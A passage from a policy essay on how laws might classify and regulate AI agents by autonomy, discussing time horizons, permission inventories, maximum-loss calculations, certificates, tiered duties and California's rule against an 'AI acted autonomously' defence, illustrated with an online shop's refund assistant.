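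The time horizon would be more useful for deciding when to review a law. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth in a year. If the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter, the growth would still be between 8-fold and 13-fold. This gives regulators good reason to review their rules sooner than every four years.

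### Reading the agent's code

Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, propose a score that requires no test runs. An assessor reads the orchestration code, which connects a model to its tools and controls what happens next, and scores it for the impact the agent can have and the human oversight built into it. They demonstrate the method on applications made with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents.

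In the purchasing assistant's code, an assessor would look for the function that sends payments and the instruction that makes it wait for a clerk. Deleting that instruction would change the oversight score without any change to the model. The method is also cheap and safe, because the assessor doesn't have to connect an untested agent to a real bank account.

An assessment of the main code alone can miss what the customer does with the product. Suppose the code makes the assistant wait for approval of payments above a limit in the customer's settings. The code is the same whether that limit is €0 or €1 million. A developer could also get a better score by moving the payment function into a separate service that the assessor never sees. The assessor therefore needs the settings and the connected programs as well as the main code.

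Many other technical scores measure skill. Lassiter and Bent describe an index that gives an agent one point for each good use of a tool, subtracts one point for each misuse and half a point for each time the agent ignores a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that used tools well eight times, misused one once and ignored a better one once, in ten opportunities, would score 0.65. It could get that score whether or not a person approved each use, so the index does little to help classify autonomy.

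### An inventory of permissions

A permission inventory records what a particular agent may do in one company. For each tool, it might list the limits on single payments and daily totals, the systems the agent can read or change, the actions that need approval, and whether the agent can start other agents. The inventory measures the deployment, and much of the information is already in the settings of bank accounts, databases and other programs.

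Safin and Balta provide a scale that could organise such a list. Besides the five levels of autonomy they adapted from Feng and colleagues, they define five levels of "agency", based on what an agent can reach and how easily someone can undo its actions:

1. It works only with the text it receives.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but cannot change them.
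4. It can make outside changes that are easy to reverse, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make changes that are costly to reverse, such as payments and final submissions.

The scale treats reversibility and approval separately. A payment is hard to reverse whether a clerk or a machine authorised it. An agent that continuously reads new legislation and posts summaries may be highly autonomous, but it can do little direct damage because it is only at the third level. A law could impose light duties on it and concentrate on agents that reach the fifth level without approval.

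A regulator could also calculate the most money an agent could lose before a person checks its work. If n agents may each spend up to c a day and a person checks them every d days, the maximum loss is n × c × d. One agent with a daily limit of €5,000 and a weekly check could lose up to €35,000. If it may start three others with the same limit, the maximum rises to €140,000.

Companies could game the inventory by dividing permissions among agents that appear on separate lists, or by recording a check that nobody really performs. Preventing the first requires a rule that counts agents together when they work on the same task or share an owner. Detecting the second requires testing the human reviewer, for example with the planted mistakes described in the section on nominal approval. An agent may also have access that nobody meant to give it, such as through a password stored in a shared folder,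 so an inspector should compare the inventory with logs of what the agent did.

Access can also depend on someone outside the company. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes a case in which a US court found that an AI agent does not necessarily inherit its user's permission to enter a website. The court's order is on hold during an appeal. If the appeals court upholds this reasoning, a company could not justify an entry in its inventory just by showing that an employee had an account.

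### Who measures

The companies that know most about a system often have reason to keep outsiders from checking it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could disclose that the redactions existed, so readers know they cannot check the full basis for its conclusions.

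That arrangement was voluntary. METR also chooses which models to measure and does not promise to cover them all. In May 2026 its list had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. The EU's code of practice gives independent evaluators an important role in assessing the riskiest models, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, but providers can choose another way to comply with the AI Act. A law that used any of these measures for classification would need to give the assessor a right of access, and probably a way to show the regulator confidential evidence without publishing it.

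Feng and colleagues propose that a third party issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, its tools and the environment where it works. To get one, the developer would submit a structured argument with evidence for the third party to evaluate. A coding agent might be certified to run alone on test software but only at the "approver" level when it releases software to customers.

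The certificate is more useful than a general safety label because it is tied to particular conditions. If the customer adds a tool, the old certificate should no longer be enough. But the issuer may not learn about the new tool. Developers may also choose a lenient issuer if they pay for certificates and can choose who issues them. A regulator would have to supervise the issuers and inspect some deployments itself.

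### Levels and lists that a regulator can change

The simplest way to attach duties is to set a low threshold for coverage and add duties at each higher level of autonomy. For example, every company with an agent might have to keep a log, while only those with more autonomous agents would need an outside assessment. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* suggests that policymakers could distinguish systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact. Using more than one of these criteria would avoid treating a harmless agent that runs on its own like one that controls a bank account.

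A legislature could instead list critical functions, such as committing money or deleting records, and let a regulator add to the list. The European Commission's power to add high-risk uses to Annex III of the AI Act works this way. Before adding a use, the Commission must consider the system's autonomy and how easily people can correct or reverse its results. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block an addition by objecting within three months.

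This is faster than passing a new law, but the Commission can add only uses, such as evaluating tenants, and only in existing areas. It could not add "paying money without approval" as a function that is high-risk in every industry. It has broader power over general-purpose models under Article 51, because it can change the computing threshold for systemic risk as technology develops. A law on agents could combine the two powers by letting a regulator change both the list of functions and the numerical limits.

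A power to extend a list is of little use unless someone has to consider using it, so a law can set fixed review dates. The AI Act requires a yearly review of its high-risk uses and a review every four years of whether to add new areas. On the present trend, the time horizon would grow about tenfold between two yearly reviews, so a law might also require an early review whenever the horizon had quadrupled, which now takes around seven months. The regulator would then examine what agents were doing in practice, but no company's duties would change automatically.

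### A rule that does not define autonomy

California has a rule that needs no threshold of autonomy. Under a statute passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The online shop could not avoid a claim over a mistaken refund by showing that its assistant had decided on the refund alone.

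Autonomy creep does not affect the statute in one respect, because a company cannot gain or lose a defence by changing how autonomous its software is. Courts can also apply the rule without deciding whether a clerk's approval was real, though they may still need to decide whether the software was AI.

However, Baker McKenzie explains that defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others under the statute. A company might therefore still invoke its agent's autonomy by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The company's permission inventory could help a court assess that argument by showing which harmful actions the company had made possible.

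The E-SIGN Act of 2000, an older federal law that also deals with responsibility, does define the systems it covers. In the text Baker McKenzie quotes, an "electronic agent" is an automated means that acts, fully or partly, "without review or action by an individual". This definition is close to Osmond and Jego's confirmation test, which came a quarter of a century later, and it also covers systems that ask for approval only sometimes. A contract made by such an agent can bind a person if the agent's action is legally attributable to that person, which the law leaves courts to decide.

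Liability rules work mainly after harm has occurred and someone has sued. If the shop's assistant wrongly refused €5 to each of 10,000 customers, most would probably not sue. A regulator with access to the logs could find the pattern much sooner.

### One design, applied to the online shop

These parts can work together. Suppose a law puts every AI system that can act on an outside system in tier 1, where the company using it must keep a permission inventory and a log. An agent enters tier 2 if the maximum loss it could cause before a human check exceeds €10,000, and the company must then register it, test its reviewers and report serious mistakes. Above €100,000 the agent enters tier 3, where the company needs a certificate that states the agent's maximum permissions. The regulator can put certain functions, such as closing customers' accounts, in a higher tier whatever the possible loss.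 California's rule on liability applies to everyone, including companies below tier 1.

The online shop from the first section widens its assistant's permissions over a year. A manager checks its work once a week.

| Month | What the assistant may do | Maximum loss before a check | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Draft replies for a clerk to send | None | Below tier 1 |
| March | Answer customers by itself | No direct payments | 1 |
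| May | Pay refunds of up to €20, and €500 a day in total | €3,500 | 1 |
| August | Pay refunds of up to €200, and €5,000 a day in total | €35,000 | 2 |
| November | Start three helpers, each with its own €5,000 daily limit | €140,000 | 3 |

The model could stay the same all year, and refunds would not be on the EU's high-risk list at any point. Because the tiers depend on total permissions, the shop could not avoid tier 2 by raising its limits in small steps. Officials would need a baseline only for changes without a monetary value, and could use the last reviewed version as that baseline.

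In November the shop could return to tier 2 by giving all four agents one shared limit of €5,000, or by checking their work every day, which would reduce the maximum loss to €20,000. Both would be legitimate ways to avoid the heavier duties because, unlike deleting an agent's memory every night, they reduce the possible damage.

Parts of this design are already law, but no jurisdiction appears to have combined them for software agents.

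| Part | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Low floor for scope | In force in the EU AI Act |
| Duties that rise with a level of autonomy | In force for cars in California, and a proposal for agents |
| Permission inventory | A proposal as a general legal duty, although US cybersecurity agencies recommend limited access and logs |
| Autonomy certificates | A proposal |
| Power to extend a list of uses, with review dates | Enacted in the EU AI Act, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
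| Code scores or time horizons as legal thresholds | Proposals at most |
| No defence that the AI acted autonomously | In force in California |

### Cost, false precision and discretion

Small companies could reasonably object to the cost. The shop would have to update its inventory whenever it changed a permission, and certificates would be much more expensive. If 2,000 companies each needed four assessments a year, and each assessment took one person a week, the issuers would need about 175 full-time assessors. Gardhouse and colleagues already doubt that governments have enough technical experts to supervise agents.

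Software could produce most of the inventory from existing settings, and for its own security, a company needs to know what its agents can access. The cost of the certificates is harder to justify. An issuer could reduce the number of assessments by approving a range of permissions in advance, as the FDA does with planned changes to medical devices. The legislature could also raise the €100,000 threshold if it found that most certificates covered agents that had never caused serious losses. Even with these changes, the legislature should probably introduce the certificates last.

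A second objection is that the numbers look more exact than they are. This objection is decisive against using time horizons as thresholds but weaker against a spending limit, because a bank can enforce €5,000 exactly. The maximum loss is still only a rough measure of harm, since €35,000 in mistaken refunds may matter less than one wrongly cancelled order for medicine. The list of critical functions partly corrects this. Officials can also explain a monetary threshold more easily than a score that combines money, privacy and safety using invented weights. Treating €9,900 and €10,100 differently would still be somewhat arbitrary, as most legal limits are.

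Companies may be more worried about the regulator's discretion. A business could build a product around tier 1 and find a year later that the regulator had moved the product's main function to tier 3. Discretion can also weaken a law, as it did when New York read its hiring law narrowly.

The legislature can limit this power by setting the criteria for a change, requiring published reasons and a notice period, and allowing companies to appeal. It could also let elected representatives block a change, as the EU does. Such limits slow the regulator, and limits as narrow as the eight areas in Annex III can prevent it from acting on a danger it has correctly identified. For agents, it seems better to let the regulator add functions in any industry but require a notice period of, say, six months, with a shorter one when an agent has already caused serious harm.
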